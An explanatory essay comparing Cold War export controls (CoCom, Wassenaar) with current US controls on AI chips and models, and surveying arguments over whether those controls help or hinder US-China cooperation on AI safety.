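# Cold War export controls and whether AI chip and model controls can coexist with safety cooperation between rivals

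## What CoCom, Wassenaar and the AI controls are

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the equipment used to make them, and it now restricts some AI models too. American and Chinese officials have also held talks on the catastrophic risks of AI. People disagree about whether the two policies can last together, since the United States needs China's help to reduce those risks while treating it as a rival to hold back.

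The closest precedent for the AI controls is the Cold War's Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to restrict technology exports to communist states. For much of that time, the United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating over nuclear weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body, succeeded CoCom in 1996 and still exists, but the AI controls operate mostly outside it.

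### Licences and dual-use goods

In US practice, the term "export licence" has covered more than a permit for a single shipment. Flowe (1985), in *Export Licensing of Computer Equipment and Technology*, a lawyer's guide to the rules of the time, told exporters to assume that nearly every export needs a licence and to ask only which type. A company could ship under a "general licence" by following the published rules, but for a "validated licence" it had to apply and wait for approval. The type depended on both the item and the destination, so the same product could fall under a general licence for one country and a validated licence for another. The rules still applied after the goods left the US, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American computer abroad had to ask the US government, just as an American firm would.

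The State Department administers separate rules for arms, while the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Flowe roughly distinguished the two by design. A computer built to military specifications, or adapted for a military purpose, fell under the arms rules, while an ordinary commercial machine usually stayed with Commerce.

Dual-use goods cause most of the difficulty, because the buyers a government refuses usually have a plausible civilian purpose. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed an American manufacturer to sell the Soviet Union five systems for finding oil. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later faulted the government for this, because processors inside the equipment could also help a navy hunt submarines. Such a risk can exist even when everything on the application is true. Applications require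 much more information about the end user than about the exporter because the licensing official has to judge what a buyer might do with a machine years after delivery.

Sharing knowledge can also require a licence. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for China policy, describes how American officials in the late 1970s shifted their attention from finished products to the know-how for designing and making them. A Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments had argued in 1976 that this know-how was what counted. The change matters a good deal for safety cooperation because knowledge is often all that experts have to share.

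### CoCom

CoCom grew out of private talks among the United States, Britain and France in the late 1940s, around the time of the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb. Its founders agreed on the framework in November 1949, though the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that they ever wrote an agreement down. The committee began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the final total to seventeen members, including every NATO country except Iceland.

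CoCom was kept informal because a treaty would have gone before national parliaments, and several European governments did not want to defend a peacetime embargo in public. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991), a legal study of the committee, reports that members recorded their agreements on procedure as footnotes to the control lists. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, and its decisions took effect when each member wrote them into its own law. In the early years, much of the pressure to comply came from American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never carried out the threat, and by the late 1950s the aid had shrunk too far for it to mean much. European and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s that they still found the committee useful, so coercion cannot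 fully explain its survival.

CoCom's members kept three control lists. One covered arms and another covered atomic energy, including reactors and their fuel. These two caused little argument. Most of the committee's work came from the third, the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. A member needed the others' permission to sell some of these goods. It could sell others freely up to a fixed quantity, and a few if it monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The lists were secret, but a patient reader could reconstruct most of the industrial list by taking the published American list and removing the items marked as controlled only by the United States.

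The embargo list grew during the Korean War and shrank when tension eased. It had 86 entries in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 and 118 in July 1958. In 1976 it had 149. These counts are a crude measure, because one entry may cover a single type of press and another a whole class of computers.

CoCom's members had to agree unanimously on every decision, including removing an item from the control list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) accepted that rule for adding items but considered it a mistake for removing them. One member's objection could keep a control in place after the others had stopped believing in it, and they might then enforce it badly.

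Controls on China changed more than those on the Soviet Union. During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. The gap between the two embargoes, the "China differential", lasted until 1957, when the members put China under the same controls as the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, argue that CoCom was meant for long competition with another superpower, while ChinCom was meant to punish China for fighting in Korea. They add that ChinCom tends to be the reference point in Chinese policy discussions of today's controls. If they are right, American officials who present the chip rules as narrow and preventive are addressing people who have a broad, punitive embargo in mind.

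By the 1980s CoCom was treating China more leniently than the Soviet Union, a reversal of its earlier policy. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to grant no exceptions for embargoed goods bound for the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted until 1989. In 1985 the members agreed to process export requests for China faster. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had ceased to exist, and many kept their national restrictions in force until a successor was ready.

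### From an application to a CoCom exception

In November 1989 the American company Control Data applied to sell the Soviet Union six mainframe computers, worth $32 million in total, for analysing the safety of civilian nuclear reactors. The company said no Western supplier had ever sent the country such powerful computers, according to *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A sale like this had to clear the American licensing system and then CoCom.

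The exporter first filed a form with the Commerce Department giving the computer's specifications, the number of machines, their price, the buyer, any intermediaries and the intended use. Officials checked the names against a list of known and suspected violators. Engineers then looked at how advanced the computer was, whether the buyer could get something comparable elsewhere, and whether the intended use called for that kind of machine. For reactor analysis, for example, they asked whether a smaller computer would do. They also estimated the chance of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user.

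The Commerce Department could decide routine cases alone, but when the case involved a powerful computer for a communist country, it consulted other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Defense had the main say on what counted as a threat to national security. The departments had to agree, and if they could not, the case went to more senior committees and, as a last resort, to the president. Politics could influence the decision at that stage. In July 1978, for example, President Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision the following April.

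The US government blocked many proposed sales itself. Time magazine reported that Defense Department scientists grew alarmed at the prospect of a Cyber 76, another Control Data computer, in Moscow. The Pentagon was already using an earlier model in the series for intelligence work, including analysing satellite data and reports on Russian submarines. Carter at first favoured the sale but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department denied the licence.

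If Washington supported a sale, the allies' say in it depended on the equipment. Governments could license some lesser equipment at their own discretion, and other items got a lighter review in Paris, where the committee sat. The most powerful computers needed a full CoCom exception, which was permission from all the members for one of them to sell a listed item in a particular case. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, an article from when CoCom had fifteen members, describes a processing speed above which a computer needed this full exception, so any one government could block the sale.

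Delegates considered exception requests at a weekly meeting. Each government had eighteen days to answer, with an automatic two-week extension if there was no decision. The United States missed the deadline most often. A government could approve the request, refuse it or ask for changes, such as a less powerful machine or limits on who could use it and for what. From 1976 some computer licences also gave the supplier's representatives the right to enter the computer room and check how the machine was being used. The Department of Defense had studied similar safeguards in *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975), when IBM proposed to computerise bookings for the Soviet state travel agency.

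CoCom members rarely refused a request outright. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, they approved 836 and turned down 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The rest were still pending or had gone back to the applicant. These figures make CoCom look more permissive than it was, because companies that expected a refusal often did not apply, the US government stopped some sales before they reached CoCom, and governments sometimes preferred to settle awkward cases privately at a high level. Raanan puts the exceptions approved from 1971 to 1975, the height of détente, at $590 million, under one per cent of what CoCom countries exported to the proscribed states. Requests were mainly for computers, and American firms, which led the world in making them, filed about half of all requests.

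A government that failed to win approval in Paris could still declare the sale a matter of national interest and go ahead. Members did this only about a dozen times in the committee's first thirty years, which suggests that they took the unanimity rule seriously even though it was not legally binding.

Control Data got its licence in August 1990, nine months after it applied. So the system could let a safety project through, even one that needed the most powerful computers yet sent to the Soviet Union. But nine months is slow if the hazard is urgent, and the licence came when the Cold War was ending and the members were already shortening their control lists.

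### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The states that founded Wassenaar in 1996 wanted to keep some coordination of export controls, even though they no longer had a common enemy. Its 42 members include Russia and several other former targets of CoCom, but not China. The arrangement names no target country, although Lind and Mastanduno say that most members had states such as North Korea and Iran in mind.

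Like CoCom, Wassenaar keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods and has no treaty behind it. The big difference is that a CoCom member needed the consent of all the others to sell a top-end computer to Moscow, whereas each Wassenaar government decides for itself whether to license a listed item. Wassenaar members exchange information about their exports in the hope that openness will encourage restraint.

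Wassenaar retains the unanimity rule only for changes to its common lists, so Russia, as a member, can block an update. It did so in 2022 and 2023, when members proposed new entries for advanced technologies. Spain, the Netherlands and the United States then adopted their own controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Washington therefore could not have imposed the AI controls through Wassenaar, even if it had wanted to. Wassenaar includes Russia and has no power over individual sales, so it is poorly suited to denying technology to China.

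### The American controls on AI

The current controls started with a rule of October 2022. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's several layers. It blocked China from buying the most advanced chips, which developers need by the thous
and to train the largest AI models. It also covered the software for designing such chips, the equipment for making them, and the components from which a Chinese firm might build that equipment itself. The approach depended on a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries dominating each of those steps.

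A month before the rule appeared, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as AI. The government called its method a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict control of a few critical items and ordinary trade in the rest.

The controls have since expanded. An update in October 2023 covered chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had modified to fall just below the original limits. It also extended licensing to more than forty other countries to make diversion harder. Changes in 2024 added the high-speed memory that feeds data to AI chips and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled goods. The second Trump administration added about eighty Chinese firms to the list in its first months.

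As of December 2026, the controls cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and some AI models, and a November 2026 rule deals with data centres. The policy is less than a total embargo, because chips below the limits can be sold more freely and the US government decides which sales to allow for a range of chips above them. The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200.

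Allies take part in the AI controls, but they have no committee equivalent to CoCom. Japan and the Netherlands adopted matching restrictions on chipmaking equipment after negotiations with Washington. The United States also uses extraterritorial controls, which restrict what foreign companies may sell from other countries. For example, a machine built outside the United States can need an American licence if its maker used American technology or components.

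Under CoCom, a government that wanted an exception for a safety project had to persuade every other member. Today, the US government largely decides on its own whether to license a product under American jurisdiction. Exceptions should therefore be quicker to grant, but they are also easier to withdraw, because no allied government has agreed to the decision or has a formal right to object when it changes.

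### Four kinds of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation is joint or coordinated work by rivals to reduce catastrophic risk, from a telephone line to an inspection regime. When analyzing export controls, it is most useful to sort this cooperation by how much each side has to reveal.

Crisis communication reveals less than any other form of safety cooperation. Governments agree on whom to call and what to report when an AI system causes serious damage or an accident could look like an attack. The caller discloses that something has happened and perhaps where, but neither side needs to explain how its models work. A chip embargo barely affects the arrangement.

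The next kind of cooperation is exchanging risk assessments and test methods. Two governments might compare the dangers that worry them most, or share a procedure for finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A country that shares a demanding test shows what it can measure, and its results hint at what its best models can do. Developers who have a test of ability can also train models to do better on it. Because export controls can cover technical knowledge, an exchange between specialists may raise a licensing question even if no goods cross a border.

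In a transfer of protective technology, one side gives or sells the other something that makes the recipient's systems safer, such as a tool for detecting misuse or a method for guarding model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) against theft. Control Data's computers for reactor safety were one such transfer. They show the difficulty, because a computer that can simulate a reactor accident can also simulate other things. In AI, the same worry is called capability spillover, the extent to which sharing a safety method also makes the recipient's systems more powerful. Some methods probably cause very little spillover and others a lot, so a single rule for all protective technology would be too strict for some methods or too loose for others.

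Verified limits reveal the most information. Rivals accept a restriction, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model, and let each other check that it holds. Checking could require access to data centres, operating records or the chips themselves, and inspectors learn from whatever they see. Chip controls make this harder because a country that has acquired chips in defiance of an embargo has a strong reason to hide how many it owns, which is among the first things an inspector would need to know.

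## The case for pursuing controls and safety cooperation together

People who want to pursue both controls and safety cooperation generally reject linkage, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. In their view, China should not be able to get more chips by promising to take safety seriously. They disagree a good deal about how the two policies relate. Some think the two can run side by side as long as officials keep them apart. Others think the controls are themselves a safety measure, or that tighter controls would eventually push China into accepting limits on its AI.

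### Separate tracks and parallel action

After their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping the dialogue modest. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of dangers, including models that help hackers, models that make it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors bad enough to damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare methods for testing models before release and keeping them under control, without either side making concessions in return for what it learned.

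Export controls would stay off the agenda, which would restrain Washington as well as Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want American officials to use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the purpose of export controls. For example, they oppose pressing China to stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone may download. Chinese developers depend heavily on such releases to spread their technology, so Beijing would see the request as another attempt to hold its industry back.

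MacCarthy and Schonander see a 2024 joint statement as a possible model. In it, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already favoured the policy for its own reasons. Neither had to make concessions to get the other's agreement, so there was nothing to trade for access to chips.

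The drawback of this separation is that it rules out some transfers of protective technology. In their Brookings proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, because they consider it politically impossible in Washington. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so that they could strengthen their defences. Giving Chinese institutions that access would be a transfer of the kind the proposal excludes.

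Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment gives the fullest account of why cooperation might survive the rivalry, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country tests its models and builds safeguards because it thinks its own security requires them, "regardless of what the other does". If that is right, a new chip restriction gives Beijing no good reason to drop its safeguards, because dropping them would hurt China first.

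The talks would help each side do this work better and let each see something of what the other is doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the rival has abandoned safety to go faster. If a Chinese official says that China takes some risk "very seriously", a detailed conversation will often show whether anyone there has thought hard about it, so Sheehan doesn't ask American officials to trust their counterparts. He favors sharing methods that make models much safer and only slightly more capable, and he expects to learn something in return. China has spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, and its researchers may well find the next important safeguard.

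Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials will offer more safety work only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

Parallel action makes the most sense for precautions that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as checking whether a model can help design a pathogen. A slowdown in AI development is much harder to fit into this approach, because a country that slows down alone may lose its position. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach might prove insufficient. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

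### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, and before that worked on arms control with Russia. He expects less from the talks in the near term than Sheehan does, but hopes for more later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI. He thinks Chinese leaders will refuse any agreement that would stop them from catching up, as long as they believe they can close that gap and don't fear reprisal for cheating.

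McGuire would therefore combine a narrow safety dialogue with a "maximum pressure" campaign. Chinese firms can still buy some American chips, smuggle others through third countries, rent them in foreign data centres, or make their own with American equipment. He wants Washington to close all of these routes. By his figures, China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat to their security, and might accept limits on their own systems to get even modest limits on America's. They would probably comply, because they would expect the United States to detect any cheating with its superior models.

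It is doubtful that falling further behind would make China more willing to negotiate. McGuire points out that China has long refused substantive nuclear arms control with the United States, but China has had far fewer warheads that whole time. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. A bigger American lead would give them more reason to think so. It also isn't obvious why Washington would accept limits on itself once it had a two-year lead and a rival with little leverage.

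The fear that McGuire hopes to create could also backfire. Like him, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States should compete and cooperate at the same time, which they call a "dual-track strategy". But they warn that if the Chinese Communist Party saw American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They want American leaders to reassure Beijing that the United States does not aim to threaten the party's rule.

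McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander agree that, for now, the dialogue should cover safety and leave out chips. Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire as proof that someone can want much tougher controls and still support talks. But McGuire hopes the talks will lay the foundation for agreed limits on both countries' AI. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn a technical exchange into an arms control negotiation, and they would consider red lines or release restrictions only after gradually building confidence.

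They also differ on what should happen outside the talks. McGuire wants pressure on China to rise while the talks go on. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) presents the same dialogue as an "off-ramp" from an escalating conflict. One dialogue seems unlikely to serve both purposes for long.

### The claim that controls are a safety measure

A supporter of separate tracks could think the chip controls were a commercial mistake and still want the safety talks. Others make the stronger claim that withholding chips from China itself reduces catastrophic risk, and they give three main reasons.

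One argument for pursuing both is that controls could allow more time for safety work. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic urged democracies not to squander their lead in computing power by making it easier for China to catch up. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* summarises the safety argument. If Chinese models draw level, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and both governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

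Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since linked the lead to a deliberate slowdown. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spend it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He wants to keep the chip controls during that time. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls on the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes American steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

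Amodei wants tighter export controls than the present ones. He told Bloomberg in January that selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington now licenses, was "crazy" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November essay also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei responds to the worry that a slowdown would let China win by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

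The second reason is that a smaller group of developers should be easier to coordinate. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to the researcher Zilan Qian, compares this with nuclear weapons. The essay ranks containment with engagement above containment alone, and both above engagement alone. It also acknowledges a political problem, since people may agree that few should control powerful AI but disagree about who they should be. According to the essay, American researchers tend to assume that the answer is the United States and its allies, and then don't understand why Chinese colleagues won't help.

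The essay also concedes that controls hamper engagement somewhat, and doubts that safety requires holding back Chinese frontier models at their current level. That doubt is hard to maintain after Anthropic judged Mythos too risky for public release. The essay proposes stopping chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad remote access to computing power, monitored for dangerous uses. This proposal is still interesting because the United States could cut off access to rented chips in a crisis, but not to chips already sold.

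Finally, chip controls may limit misuse. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, treats them as a form of nonproliferation and wants advanced chips to include technology that can verify their location. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a frontier model itself, but it could download a Chinese open-weight model and remove the safeguards. Slower progress by Chinese developers would therefore delay such a group's access to a really dangerous model. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* also counts mass surveillance and other human rights abuses as misuse, but Beijing is unlikely to accept these as shared safety concerns.

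The whole argument can be written as a series of premises:

1. Chip controls keep Chinese developers further behind American ones than they would otherwise be. (Empirical)
2. American companies, or their government, will use some of that lead to slow down and work on safety. (Empirical)
3. The time they gain is long enough to reduce the risk substantially. (Empirical)
4. A smaller number of frontier developers makes limits easier to agree on and misuse less likely. (Empirical)
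5. It is acceptable for the United States and its allies to decide who those developers are. (Value judgement)
6. China will cooperate on safety while the controls remain in force. (Empirical)
7. Therefore the United States should keep the controls and seek safety cooperation at the same time.

The separate-tracks proposal depends only on China being willing to cooperate while the controls are in place. McGuire's plan depends on his stronger prediction that tighter controls will make China more cooperative than it is now.

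The claim that controls slow China down has reasonable support. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American team at the 2024 AI talks with China in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). According to McGuire, Chinese companies and officials also describe the controls as their biggest constraint, though they have an obvious reason to say so. But chips aren't the only way to catch up. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China but can only delay when it gets very powerful AI. On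 that view, Washington should negotiate while it still has the advantage.

It is less certain whether American companies will use their lead to improve safety. Controls on China do nothing about the race between American companies, and Amodei writes that AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, when the controls were already in force. Anthropic has committed to an experimental fourteen-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by about two months. An eight-month lead could be long enough for that delay, provided China didn't use the time to catch up.

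The biggest disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, which is roughly the lead McGuire hopes tighter controls would produce. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so China would probably have to slow down too. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume slowly and look for ways to slow China down. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the controls can't provide enough, and their value for safety depends largely on whether they help or hinder a deal.

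### If Beijing does not keep the tracks separate

Washington alone cannot keep chip controls out of safety talks. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a mismatch between delegations and recommend that both governments send senior officials together with experts. McGuire thinks it showed that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology, in which case better staffing won't solve the problem.

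Parallel action is a partial answer because both governments would still have their own reasons to test models and prevent accidents if the talks failed over chips. They would lose the exchange of methods and some knowledge of what the other was doing, which matters, but their domestic safety work could continue.

Different organisations can also handle controls and safety cooperation. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* notes that the US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia lead much of the engagement. A Chinese researcher who distrusts the first group may still work with the second. This division helps with research and testing methods, but private organisations can't run a government crisis line or give inspectors access to a military data centre.

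China's conduct partly supports the separate-tracks view. It joined the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and agreed to the 2026 dialogue while the chip controls were in force, so it doesn't demand looser controls before every kind of cooperation. But China gave up little by taking these steps, and they are weaker evidence of whether it would accept limits on its AI.

An agreement to cap computing power would make it much harder to keep chips out of the safety dialogue. Once China had to declare its chips, it would have a strong reason to ask how many more it could buy. McGuire wants to keep the two separate, but he also hopes the dialogue will lead to agreed limits on AI. If those limits apply to computing power, the negotiators will have to discuss chips.

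## The case that controls obstruct cooperation or should be traded for it

Critics of the chip controls make two independent arguments. One is that the controls make it harder to work with China on safety. The other is that Washington should offer to loosen them in return for a safety agreement. The two conflict slightly in practice, because a government that plans to trade its controls for an agreement has to keep them until it gets one.

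### How controls could damage safety work

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, objects to calling export controls "AI safety" at all. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* gives her account of American researchers who share their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or simply assume that Chinese nationals support it. She quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. She thinks that treating export controls and AI safety as the same thing sets back the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere.

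Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, makes a broader attack in his mid-2025 Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He argues that the people who first proposed restricting computing power were worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists, and that Washington then narrowed the idea to China. Chinese companies would have to be part of any worldwide safety regime. Triolo concluded that American policy had blocked such a regime and would continue to block it. This looks too strong now that the two governments have agreed to a dialogue with the controls still in force, though a dialogue is far less than a regime.

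There are three separate mechanisms in these arguments, and the evidence for them differs.

The controls may make safety proposals look like another means of holding China back. Chinese officials have linked the two for years. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, China's State Council reported that the Chinese side had declared support for global AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and repression". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a fantasy for the United States to suppress China and still expect it to "dance to the tune" in a dialogue. Beijing made similar complaints in November 2026, when Washington extended its licensing rules to more countries and to rented computing power. The Foreign Ministry called the new rule economic coercion that went against the two sides' "common understandings" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*,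 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

Such statements are weak evidence about what Chinese officials believe, because a government that wants chips would protest whatever it thought about safety. Seven weeks before the November protests, a Chinese spokesperson was still offering to continue the AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But the suspicion is reasonable. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review notes that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and argues that getting China to take the risks seriously is no longer the difficulty. If so, doubts about American motives matter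 more than they used to. They should do little harm to a crisis hotline, which would require China to give up nothing, but a lot of harm to a proposed cap on training, which would slow China down.

The controls may also push China towards its own chips, which would reduce Washington's leverage and its knowledge of China's chip supply. An early essay in TIME recommended keeping Chinese commercial companies dependent on foreign chips built with American technology, and refusing sales only for military uses or human rights abuses, because dependence had given Washington its leverage over Huawei. The loss of knowledge gets less attention but bears more directly on safety, because an inspector checking a cap on computing power would need to know how many chips had been sold. Nvidia knows roughly how many it has sold to China, but nobody in Washington has Huawei's sales figures.

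The usual reply, given by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), is that Beijing has been funding its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls. So the controls didn't start the effort, but they may have sped it up. By mid-May 2026 no Chinese company had bought any of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale, which Brookings attributes to Beijing's repeated objections. It is hard for Washington to influence Beijing by withholding chips that Beijing has turned down.

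Finally, the controls may strengthen opponents of engagement in both Washington and Beijing. When Anthropic published its May 2026 paper calling for tighter controls, Triolo wrote that describing Chinese progress as a product of loopholes and theft "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", as Domino Theory reports. From the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, concedes that treating China purely as a rival may produce agreement in Washington, but warns that it leaves less room for practical work on shared risks. Triolo also notes that several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which makes it harder for their staff to attend international conferences. Qian, in *Bridge or Border*, argues that making scientists choose between the two countries leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats.

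It is hard to say how much of this hostility the controls cause, since hostility also produced the controls. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed hawkish attitudes in both countries among the obstacles facing CnAISDA, the body through which China takes part in international work on AI safety. They also listed two obstacles that have little to do with chips: the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities and the uncertain future of CnAISDA's American counterpart.

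Lifting the controls would not undo all three kinds of damage. Researchers could immediately meet part of Qian's objection by describing the controls as a national security policy and not using the word "safety". But China's chip industry would not shut down if Nvidia returned, so the argument about dependence is a stronger case against imposing the controls in 2022 than for removing them now.

### Mallaby's proposal

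Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), supported the chip controls in a Washington Post essay in January 2023. He changed his mind in 2026 after eight days in China promoting a book. He told The Wire China that in about thirty conversations there, people kept raising AI safety before he did. Friends who had worked on the controls in the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited, since his own Chinese translator told him that only an elite was discussing safety and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development.

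Mallaby separates two dangers. The first is that China might use powerful AI against the United States, which he would handle as the Cold War powers handled each other, through deterrence and perhaps agreed limits on arms. The second, which he considers more likely, is that criminals and terrorists might get hold of it, especially if a Chinese company releases something like Anthropic's Mythos as an open-weight model. To prevent this, he wants an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The American and Chinese governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would not allow open weights for dangerous ones. Mallaby argues that other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

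He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain. But he calls the controls "an act of aggression" that can't be good for a dialogue. He thinks removing or loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if it would secure the agreement. He estimates that they have put China only about six months behind.

In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with McGuire, Mallaby adds that Washington had to choose in 2022 between making China the enemy and getting its help in keeping AI from everyone else, and it chose the first. McGuire answers that the Biden administration considered cooperation and rejected it. He and his colleagues thought that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than a large American lead, and they didn't expect Beijing to act in good faith. He also denies that a deal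 requires concessions, because China has its own reason to sign if it doesn't want terrorists to have biological weapons either.

That is a good objection to offering inducements for the parts of the deal that China wants anyway. Mallaby himself expects Beijing to restrict a Mythos-type model at home to protect its own networks. He worries that it might still let companies release such a model abroad, where it would mostly threaten Western systems. Beijing has much less reason of its own to prevent that, so an inducement might make a difference there.

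### What the chips would buy

Trading chip controls for safety cooperation works only if China wants the chips enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that they will stay valuable, because smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and countries gain an increasing share of AI's benefits by using smaller models widely. It faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It wants allied governments to add to the controls rather than relax them, for example by limiting what users can ask a model to do and checking who is using frontier systems through the cloud.

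If export controls are losing their value as bargaining chips, the case for trading them gets weaker each year, and a government that does trade them should do so early. McGuire thinks their value is rising. In the CFR debate he says that Huawei's best AI chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, on Huawei's own plans, will be seventeen times worse in two years. Chatham House disagrees with him about the trend, and the best time to bargain depends on which of them is right.

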